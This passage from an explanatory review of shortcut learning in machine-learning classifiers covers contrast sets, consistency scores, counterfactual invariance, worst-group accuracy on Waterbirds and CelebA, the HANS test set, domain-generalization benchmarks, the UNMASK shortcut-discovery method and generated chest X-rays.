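The example's figures also depend on an exact edit. If the editor found a new photograph of a camel on grass instead of altering the photograph of the cow, the blur would be different, and the head classifier would have to be right under two independent blurs. Its consistency would fall to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the majority vote's to about 61%. The gap between them would shrink from 16 points to under 3.

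### Reading a consistency score

Consistency cannot exceed accuracy on the same bundles, so a low value may reflect ordinary mistakes. Johnson and Marasović work out the possible range. If a model gets *a* answers right on *n* pairs, the number of fully correct pairs is at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2. On 100 contrast pairs from the example, the majority vote and the head classifier would each give about 160 correct answers out of 200, so their consistency must lie between 60% and 80%. The head classifier reaches the maximum.

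*TimeLitmus* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how events will affect a series of measurements, compares consistency with the product of the two separate accuracies, which is the consistency expected if the errors were unrelated. In the photograph example, the majority vote is right on 91.2% of the originals and 68.8% of the edited versions, so the product is 62.7%, just below its actual consistency of 64%. The head classifier scores 80% on each, for a product of 64%, but its actual consistency is 80%. A classifier that follows the ground has a product of about 13% and an actual consistency of zero, because it is right on one version exactly when it is wrong on the other.

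Johnson and Marasović consider every way of distributing the same number of correct answers among the pairs. A model's *relative consistency* is the share of these arrangements that are no more consistent than the model. With 100 pairs, it would be about 65% for the majority vote and almost 100% for the head classifier. They applied the measure to results published by Gardner and colleagues. A grammar parser and a reading-comprehension program had almost the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%. But the parser's accuracy was 55.3% and the other program's only 40.1%, so the parser's relative consistency was close to 0% and the other's was 97.8%. The calculation assumes that all examples are equally difficult. If some pairs are harder than others, a model will tend to get both halves of those pairs wrong, which raises its relative consistency even if its decision rule is no better.

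Larger bundles of questions are harder to get entirely right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave current language models easy questions in families of four variants. To pass a family, a model had to answer each variant correctly four times, for sixteen correct answers in all. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on whole families. A model with 97% accuracy and unrelated errors would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. The family score measures reliability more than reliance on spurious features, because a model can also fail a family when one variant is hard to see or when its answers vary by chance.

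A contrast set can reveal that a model uses a wrong rule, but even a perfect contrast score would not prove that it uses the intended one because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

### Necessary and sufficient features

The scores above take the core features as given. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* works from the other end and asks how strongly a feature determines the correct label. It uses three probabilities from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a feature Z and a label Y that are each either present (1) or absent (0), and with Y(Z=1) standing for the label that would result from setting Z to 1, they are:

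sufficiency = P( Y(Z=1) = 1, given Z = 0 and Y = 0 )  
necessity = P( Y(Z=0) = 0, given Z = 1 and Y = 1 )  
both = P( Y(Z=1) = 1 and Y(Z=0) = 0 )

Sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would make the label apply in a case where both are absent. Necessity is the chance that removing the feature would make the label no longer apply in a case where both are present. In the paper's simplified world, a dog's face is both sufficient and necessary for the label "dog". The combined feature "dog's face and four legs" is sufficient but not necessary, because an animal that loses one leg no longer has the feature but is still a dog.

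One of the paper's simulations is small enough to work out by hand. A feature Z₁ is present 40% of the time. The label copies Z₁, except that chance reverses it in 20% of cases. Another feature, Z₂, also copies Z₁ and has no effect on the label. In one version of the simulation, Z₂ differs from Z₁ 10% of the time, so it matches the label in

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of cases. Now change each feature while holding the other feature and the chance reversals fixed. In the 80% of cases without a reversal, the label is on when Z₁ is on and off when Z₁ is off, so the probability of both necessity and sufficiency is 0.8. Changing Z₂ never changes the label, so all three of its probabilities are zero despite the 74% match.

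Outside a simulation, nobody sees the same case with and without the feature. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* therefore uses a lower bound that needs only averages:

both ≥ P( Y = 1 after setting Z = 1 ) − P( Y = 1 after setting Z = 0 )

For Z₁ this gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is less than the true 0.8 because the calculation subtracts the reversed cases, in which adding the feature turns the label off. The bound is exact when there are no such cases. Estimating it from ordinary data also requires cases in which one feature occurs without the other. If a core and a spurious feature always occur together, the paper's method for selecting features uses neither of them.

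These probabilities describe the correct label, but they can describe a classifier if we replace the label with its prediction. For the majority vote, the ground is both necessary and sufficient for the answer "cow" in 32% of photographs, and the bound is also 32%. For the classifier that uses the head when the animal is on grass and the back when it is on sand, the bound is zero, because the classifier predicts "cow" half the time whether every animal is put on grass or on sand. Yet moving the animal changes 32% of its predictions, half of them in each direction.

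### What invariance implies for ordinary data

Making edited pairs is expensive, so Veitch and colleagues asked what counterfactual invariance would look like in unedited data. An invariant classifier can use only the part of the input that the spurious feature Z does not affect. They prove that this constrains how its predictions relate to Z and the label Y, and that the constraint depends on the process that generated the data.

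| How the data came about | What an invariant classifier's predictions must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Independent of Z among examples with the same label |
| The features cause the label, and Z and the label may share a common cause but not a selection effect | Independent of Z overall |
| The features cause the label, Z and the label may be linked by selection but have no common cause, and the link is purely spurious | Independent of Z among examples with the same label |

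*Purely spurious* means that, given Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

The photographs belong in the top row because the animal causes the shapes. The head classifier identifies 80% of the cows on grass and 80% of the cows on sand, as the theorem requires. But it labels 71% of all photographs with grass as cows and only 29% of those with sand, because most of the animals on grass are cows. Requiring overall independence would therefore rule out a classifier that ignores the ground completely. The majority vote fails the correct test because it identifies 96% of the cows on grass but only 64% of the cows on sand.

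The causal direction is reversed when a classifier predicts a product review's "helpful" votes, because the review influences the votes. Suppose book buyers write warmer reviews than other customers and also click "helpful" more readily, but warmth itself has no effect on votes. A classifier that reads only the amount of detail should then make the same range of predictions for warm and cold reviews. But among reviews with equal numbers of votes, the warm ones will tend to have less detail, because more of them are about books and needed less detail to get those votes. The same-label test would therefore reject this classifier even though it ignores warmth.

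The conditions are easy to misstate. The bottom row of the table rules out a common cause, but *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, instead requires that changing Z would leave the label unchanged. The book reviews meet that requirement, but the predictions still depend on warmth among reviews with the same number of votes.

An invariant classifier will pass the right test, but passing doesn't prove that a classifier is invariant, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge, because the test compares groups while invariance concerns single examples. For example, the classifier that switches between head and back passes the test. It identifies 80% of the cows on each ground, but moving the animal to different ground would change its answer in 32% of photographs.

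Fawkes and Evans prove that, for yes-or-no predictions, no set of independence conditions puts any bound on the share of examples whose predictions would stay the same if Z changed. Suppose an outcome is on half the time whatever the value of Z. Half the cases might always be on and half always off, so changing Z would change none of them. Or half might copy Z and half do the opposite, so changing Z would change all of them. Ordinary data look the same in both situations.

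Training a classifier to pass the test can still help in practice. Veitch and colleagues altered Amazon clothing reviews so that the form of the words "the" and "a" was spuriously correlated with the rating, for example by replacing "the" with "thexxxxx". They trained versions of BERT with a penalty for violating either the same-label condition or the overall condition. The same-label condition is the right one for these reviews because the rating causes the text. Penalizing violations of it reduced the prediction change rate to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. With the overall penalty, the rate never fell below 2.8%, and the settings strong enough to improve invariance damaged accuracy. In a test with real product categories, where the spurious feature was the review's sentiment, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

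### What invariance implies when the association changes

The same-label condition has a direct consequence for accuracy. Overall accuracy is the average, over the labels, of how often the classifier is right about each one:

accuracy = Σ P(Y = y) × P( f(X) = y, given Y = y )

If a classifier's predictions do not depend on Z among examples with the same label, changing how often Z accompanies each label does not change its accuracy, provided that the labels stay equally common and the features still arise in the same way. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* uses a similar argument to show that such a classifier is robust. The head classifier stays at 80% however often cows stand on grass, but so does the classifier that switches between head and back, which is not invariant. Stable accuracy across data sets is therefore weaker evidence than stable predictions on edited pairs.

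Veitch and colleagues prove a related result about choosing a classifier for new data in which the causal relations and the frequency of each label are the same as in training, and only the non-causal link between Z and the label has changed. If the label causes the features, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on the new data. If the features cause the label, this also requires the link to be purely spurious and to come from either selection alone or a common cause alone. If it comes from a common cause, that cause's effect must also simply add to the effect of the features that Z does not influence. Otherwise those features could relate to the label differently in each data set, and training on one would not find the best predictor for another.

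They tested this on the Amazon reviews by training classifiers on data where sentiment matched the label 30% of the time, then raising that share. When the task was to predict helpfulness, the ordinary classifier did worse than chance by the time the share reached 80%. Classifiers with the right penalty kept more of their accuracy on the new data but lost some on data like the training set, because they could no longer use the spurious link.

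The best invariant predictor is not always the best predictor, even when predictors are judged by their performance under the worst possible change in the link. For example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which other customers find more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail because enthusiasm produced it, even though it would help to predict votes in every data set. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance gives the best worst-case performance when the link is purely spurious and no combination of Z and label that occurs in the data rules out the other labels. The review example does not meet the first condition.

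## What can test groups and shifted test sets reveal?

Scores based on edited pairs require someone to make the edits. It takes less work to test the classifier separately on unedited examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. In the cow and camel example, the majority vote is 91.2% accurate overall but only 64% accurate on cows on sand. This lower accuracy is hard to see in the overall figure because only 15% of the cows stand on sand.

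### Worst-group accuracy

To calculate *worst-group accuracy*, divide the test examples into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, measure accuracy in each group, and report the lowest result:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P( f(X) = Y, given group g )

The photographs form four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The lowest group accuracy is 64% for the majority vote, 80% for the head classifier and 0% for the classifier that follows the ground. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. The majority vote would still be right at least 64% of the time if every cow were photographed on sand, provided that the photographs within each group stayed similar.

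The best-known data set for this measure is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, which gives the group sizes that *ExMap* (2024) lists:

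| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images (95%), but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough images to measure accuracy on them. Sagawa and colleagues calculate the average score by weighting each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land therefore count for only 1.2% of the average, and getting 40% of them wrong lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

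They trained the image network ResNet-50 in three ways:

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass through the training data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The average scores differ by up to 3.5 points, and the worst-group scores by up to 53. After a single pass through the training data, the network did little better than the background-only classifier. With standard settings, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it was less accurate on new images of waterbirds on land.

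Average and worst-group accuracy can also move in opposite directions. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature was gender. The strong penalty raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%, so a developer who compared only the averages would have chosen the network with lower worst-group accuracy.

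Sagawa and colleagues also used the groups in training. Their method, *group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO), minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It helps little if the network already fits every training example perfectly, because no group then has any loss left to reduce. It works much better when combined with a strong regularization penalty or a short training run. Compared with standard training, with settings tuned for both methods, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4% and lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Average accuracy would be expected to fall somewhat when a network stops using a background that matches the bird 95% of the time. These results come from ResNet-50, an old network, so they illustrate the measure but are weak evidence about current image classifiers.

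### A test set where the shortcut fails

Another approach is to build a separate test set around a suspected shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models were following three rules of thumb:

| Heuristic | The premise implies any hypothesis that... | Example where this is wrong |
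|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" |

The usual training set, a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI, favors these rules. Where the lexical overlap rule applies, it is right for 2,158 training pairs and wrong for 261. The two narrower rules are right about 95% of the time. Even the 261 exceptions may not teach a model much, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model could learn to check for "not" and otherwise keep the rule.

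McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. In half of them the hypothesis follows from the premise, and in half it does not, but the heuristics always answer that it does. They tested four models trained on MNLI, BERT and three older designs:

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, heuristic right | Lexical overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
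|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |

BERT's scores on the six parts of HANS are more systematic than guessing, which would get about half of each part right. The average of about 55% hides this pattern because it is close to what guessing would produce. BERT did not always follow the lexical overlap rule. It was right on 39% of the pairs that rearranged a phrase with "and" but on none of those that swapped subject and object.

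McCoy and colleagues tested whether the pairs on which the heuristics fail are just harder by giving part of HANS to crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. The workers averaged 76%, while an earlier study had found 92% for the same population on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But they were right on 75% of the pairs where the hypothesis follows and 77% of those where it does not, compared with about 97% and 12% for BERT. Difficulty alone does not explain BERT's gap. The human scores are probably a little high, because the team discarded 105 of 200 participants for missing a control question.

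Training on similar examples removes the failure, at least on HANS. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates to the training data, BERT scored about 100% on all six parts and did no worse on MNLI. They then left out some sentence types, including passives whose hypothesis does follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which implies "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on this type fell from 100% to zero. It had probably learned to reject every passive, because the additions still included many whose hypothesis does not follow. Once a model has trained on the templates of a test set like HANS, a high score is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate for the right reasons.

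HANS scores for today's large language models are hard to find. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for discovering shortcuts automatically, includes a new run of BERT. The model scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the pairs where lexical overlap points to the wrong label, similar to its 2019 results.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on newer models, from an experiment that removed all the nouns from MNLI pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 scored between 74% and 82% on the intact pairs. Without nouns, they kept between 36% and 56% of their advantage over guessing. RoBERTa, an older model trained specifically on MNLI, kept 72%. The models can evidently answer some pairs correctly without knowing who or what the sentences are about. But the remaining verbs and negations can be enough to justify the correct answer for some pairs,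 and the experiment does not test the three heuristics.

### Test sets from a different source

HANS works because McCoy and colleagues designed it to test for a particular shortcut. Many benchmarks are less targeted and draw their test data from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital. Researchers in *domain generalization* have developed many methods meant to train classifiers that stay accurate when the data source changes.

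Two findings suggested that shortcuts might not matter much. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared training methods on seven data sets and found that ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best specialized methods. John Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also had higher accuracy on shifted data, and that the relationship was nearly linear. They named this "accuracy on the line" (described in *Agreement-on-the-Line* by Baek, Jiang and colleagues). If models gained their ordinary accuracy from shortcuts that fail on shifted data, some of the most accurate models on ordinary data should be among the least accurate on shifted data.

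In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the benchmarks change the data, but not in a way that makes the shortcuts harmful.

The cow and camel photographs show how this can happen. Suppose the ground matches the animal in a share *q* of new photographs. The majority vote's accuracy is then 0.64 + 0.32*q*, and the head classifier's is 0.8 for any *q*. A third classifier uses the majority vote on a random half of the photographs and the head on the rest, so its accuracy is the average of theirs.

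| Ground matches animal | Head only | Vote on half | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (original source) | 80% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| 70% | 80% | 83.2% | 86.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 75.2% | 70.4% |

When the ground matches the animal in 70% of test images, the link between them is considerably weaker than before, but the classifiers that use the ground more are still more accurate. Plotting their new accuracies against their old ones would give a rising straight line. The line is flat at 50% and slopes downward below that. Using the ground therefore lowers a classifier's accuracy on a test set only if the ground misleads more often than it helps.

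Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. In this example, the condition is *q* < 1/2.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a benchmark of colored digits with three sources of images. Color predicts the label in the usual direction in two of them, at different strengths, and in the opposite direction in the third. Standard methods stayed accurate on the first two and did poorly on the third. A benchmark with only the first two would not have revealed this failure. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classifier trained in the ordinary way was nearly 99% accurate when color agreed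 with the label 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 14% when the relationship reversed. A rule that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading data sets from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). This suggests that those data sets are unsuitable for testing reliance on spurious features. The researchers recommend choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not averaging results across data sets. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for outside events that changed the data, such as a pandemic.

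*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) similarly requires that ordinary training fail on a valid benchmark. This makes sense for comparing remedies, since a remedy can't be shown to work where there is no failure to fix. But tests chosen because ordinary training fails on them cannot show how often it fails in practice. The many benchmarks with accuracy on the line might be poor tests of shortcuts but still be representative of the changes that most classifiers encounter.

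In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute that more reassuring reading. They searched standard shifted test sets for subsets where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the shifted examples. Searching enough subsets could turn up a few by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when a subset is very large or its examples share a recognizable theme, as Salaudeen and colleagues report theirs do. The overall average hid these failures by combining examples where a shortcut helped with examples where it hurt.

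### Hard examples and unknown groups

A classifier can have a low group score without relying on the spurious feature. Suppose photographers stood farther from the cows on beaches, so that the head indicates the right animal in only 64% of those photographs. The head classifier would then have a worst-group accuracy of 64%, the same as the majority vote in the original example, even though it ignores the ground.

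Waterbirds reduces this problem because the researchers chose the backgrounds, so the waterbirds on land should be about as recognizable as those on water. Nobody assigned hair color to the people in CelebA, so blond men may differ from blond women in lighting, hair length or how clearly blond they are, and any of these could lower a classifier's score.

A good group score can also mislead. The classifier that switches between head and back scores 80% in all four groups, even though its answers depend on the ground. It therefore helps to measure dependence separately from accuracy. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) reports both a classifier's accuracy and a score for how strongly it depends on a spurious attribute.

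Group scores also require someone to name the spurious feature in advance and label every test example with it. The labels do not have to be perfect, at least for training. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which gave group DRO 64 groups instead of 4. It still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. But lipstick is closely related to gender, and someone who didn't know that gender mattered might not have included it.

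Delzer and Bender tested how correction methods cope when such information is scarce. Their 2026 reproducibility study compared five methods on synthetic and real images, with little data and very strong spurious correlations:

| Method | How it tries to remove the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | Gives priority to the group with the highest loss |
| DFR | Retrains the network's last layer on a small set with balanced groups |
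| P-ClArC | Removes the spurious feature's direction from the network's internal activations |
| RR-ClArC | Penalizes sensitivity to that direction during further training |
| CFKD | Adds counterfactual images to the training data |

All the methods except CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender therefore ran those methods twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They also kept the spurious correlation in the validation data. Sagawa and colleagues had used a more balanced validation set for Waterbirds and warned that a skewed one would make tuning harder and noisier.

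The last three methods in the table draw on techniques for explaining a network's decisions, and they generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. CFKD improved performance most consistently. Bender had introduced CFKD with other colleagues in 2023, so the result would be more convincing if it came from a team with no stake in the method. The study applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although researchers usually apply it from the start of training. This gave all five methods the same starting point but may have understated how well Group DRO can perform.

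Delzer and Bender describe practical difficulties that apply whichever method performed best. Labeling groups by hand is often infeasible, and SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the smallest groups were tiny. Choosing between models was also unreliable because the validation data had too few minority examples. For instance, a validation set of 1,200 images with the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. One more mistake would lower that group's accuracy by 7 points, and a network that gets 60% of such birds right in the long run could easily score below 50% or above 70%.

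## What do pairs of original and edited examples reveal?

Editing images is one way to get more rare examples. The validation set with only 14 waterbirds on land would contain more than 250 on water, and an editor could replace the water with land in any of those images. Comparing the original and edited images also shows whether the background changes the classifier's answer about the same bird.

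A classifier's prediction should change when an edit turns a cow into a camel, but not when the edit only moves the cow from grass to sand. If the classifier still predicts "cow" after the animal has become a camel, it may be relying on anything the edit left in place, such as the ground, a fence or a watermark. If the prediction changes when only the ground does, the new ground caused the change. Label-changing edits can reveal a problem without showing which feature causes it, while label-preserving edits test a feature chosen in advance.

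### Edits that change the correct answer

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten language tasks in 2020. The editors were language researchers who knew the data well and in most cases had created it. They did not use a model's errors to choose their edits, because that would have tailored the test to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand took 17 to 50 hours. Edits for a grammar parser took 15 minutes each, partly because someone had to mark the new grammatical structure by hand.

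The team tested one strong model of the time on each task. Scores fell by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Half of the tasks appear here:

| Task | Edited examples | Original test score | Score on edited examples | Sets with every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Does a statement support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8% |
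| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |

The film review results also show how the model, BERT, failed. It was wrong on 6.2% of original reviews and 15.8% of edited ones, which adds up to 22.0%, and it failed on 22.2% of pairs. If it had often been wrong on both halves of a pair, the share of failed pairs would be well below that sum. Nearly all the failures must therefore be pairs in which it got one half right. With only two labels, this means that BERT gave the same answer to a review and to its opposite. (The calculation assumes that the 488 reviews are typical of the whole test set.)

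Edited examples might be harder than the originals. To check, the researchers tested one another on four of the tasks, using at least 100 pairs for each. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on film reviews and 1.2 on claims, much less than the models' scores did. On Quoref, which asks who or what a passage is referring to, their scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so extra difficulty may explain almost half of the model's drop.

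In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers edit examples to change their labels. *Counterfactually augmented data* combines the original and edited examples, and researchers use it for training as well as testing. One of the paper's tasks was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The training set had about 1,670 original premise-hypothesis pairs and 6,600 edited ones, roughly four per original. Half of the edits revised the premise and half the hypothesis.

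A model trained on 500,000 unedited pairs scored 90.4% on original test pairs, 74.3% on pairs with an edited hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with an edited premise. Accuracy probably fell further for edited premises because the unchanged hypothesis still contained clues to the old label. Hypotheses often contain such clues, since another model that saw only the hypotheses got 69% of the original test pairs right.

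### Repeated questions

Today's language models can give different answers to the same question, so an answer that changes after an edit may not have changed because of the edit. *Humanity's First Exam* helps to separate the effects of edits from this variation. Kelly and colleagues made the variants in its 136 families of questions by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. A variant may have a different correct answer, but it should require the same skill and be about as difficult. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on whole families.

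Comparing the family scores with repeated tries at a single question shows how much of the inconsistency is due to chance:

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries | Whole family right, four tries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

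When asked the same question several times, GPT-6.2 Astra was almost always right every time or wrong every time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was often right on some tries and wrong on others. A test of edited pairs that ran each version through Flash-Lite only once would therefore record many changes that the edits had not caused.

The exam measures consistency and does not identify the cause of an error. Even a refusal counts as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4 points. Failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, which suggests that something about the particular wording or picture mattered more than a missing skill.

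Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 read a sample of the wrong answers and label their causes. It attributed 73% of the errors to visual perception and another 8% to answering a familiar version of the question, such as giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This second category is the closest to a shortcut. A second AI judge chose the same cause in 84% of cases, but human annotators did not validate the labels, and neither judge changed the questions to test its explanation. The questions also don't represent everyday use, because the team kept only those that at least one of its calibration models had failed.

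### From a pattern in the data to a cue that the model uses

*UNMASK* automates label-preserving edits for text, starting with the search for suspicious features. It first tests BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, because earlier work had established which shortcuts these older models use.

To start the search, the language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that should not matter to the task and writes a one-line program to detect each one. A program might check whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the programs against examples. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty programs were removed.

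A statistical filter then keeps patterns that are associated with a particular label. It measures the association with an *odds ratio*, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The association must appear in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. From the patterns that pass, UNMASK selects ten, giving equal weight to the strength of the association, how common the pattern is and how often it indicates the right label.

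These steps examine only the data. The next step tests whether the trained classifier appears to follow a pattern, using examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. For negation, these are pairs in which the hypothesis contains "not" but does not contradict the premise. If the classifier labels them contradictions more often than it does similar pairs without negation, the pattern passes. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. This step still compares different examples, so something else that tends to accompany negation could be responsible for the difference.

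The final test therefore edits the examples. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The one-line program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the new pair's label without being told what it should be. If a rewrite fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with comments on what went wrong. For each accepted pair, UNMASK calculates

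Δp = P(associated label, given the edited text) − P(associated label, given the original text)

where the probabilities are the classifier's own. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and a paired *t*-test makes chance an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01). The paired test compares the average change with how much the changes vary from one pair to the next.

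Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Five of the ten show the range of results:

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average Δp for BERT, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models use it |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models use it |
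| Negation in hypothesis | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models use it |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | Only BERT uses it |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither model passes |

The developers take the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. But BERT's average drop for this pattern was larger than for two patterns that passed the test. Because the pattern was rare and hard to remove, there were only 27 edited pairs, and the developers calculate that the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The result therefore leaves open whether BERT uses the pattern. RoBERTa's results are stronger evidence for the developers' point. Edits to three patterns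 with odds ratios from 3.35 to 8.05 changed its predictions by less than 3 points but changed BERT's by 7 to 10.

UNMASK also found ten patterns in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not. Seven concern religion, race, sexual orientation or social issues such as racism. The other three are frequent use of "you", interjections, and derogatory words such as "idiot". Removing any of these patterns lowered both models' estimated probability that a comment was toxic, by averages of 24 to 67 points. These figures are upper limits for each pattern because GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns in a comment at once. When it removed them one at a time, the interjection pattern no longer passed with BERT.

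Derogatory words had the largest effect, but it is debatable whether they are spurious. Calling someone an idiot is part of what makes a comment toxic. Even if a comment remains toxic without the insult, a lower predicted probability of toxicity may be correct.

The developers also ran the test on film reviews, where they expected it to find no shortcuts. The statistical filter had picked out words such as "terrible" and "superb", which express the opinion that the label records. GPT-4o removed these words while keeping each review's sentiment, and BERT's probabilities changed by less than 1 point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested in two review collections qualified as a shortcut. This makes it less likely that the procedure finds shortcuts everywhere, although the check used only one model and one training run.

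If a classifier uses these patterns, retraining it on data where they no longer predict the label should help. The developers retrained the final layer of each toxicity classifier on groups defined by the one-line programs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, about as high as an earlier study had reached with hand-labeled groups. But the editing step contributed little to this gain. Using all ten patterns for BERT, including the one that had failed the stricter test, gave 70.7%, and the difference from 71.8% is well within the variation between training runs.

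### Generated X-rays

Editing an image without spoiling it is harder than rewriting a sentence. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) built RadCF, which generates a new version of a patient's X-ray with one attribute changed. They used it to test classifiers that detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The spurious feature was the view, meaning whether the rays enter through the patient's back, usually with the patient standing, or through the chest, often with the patient lying down.

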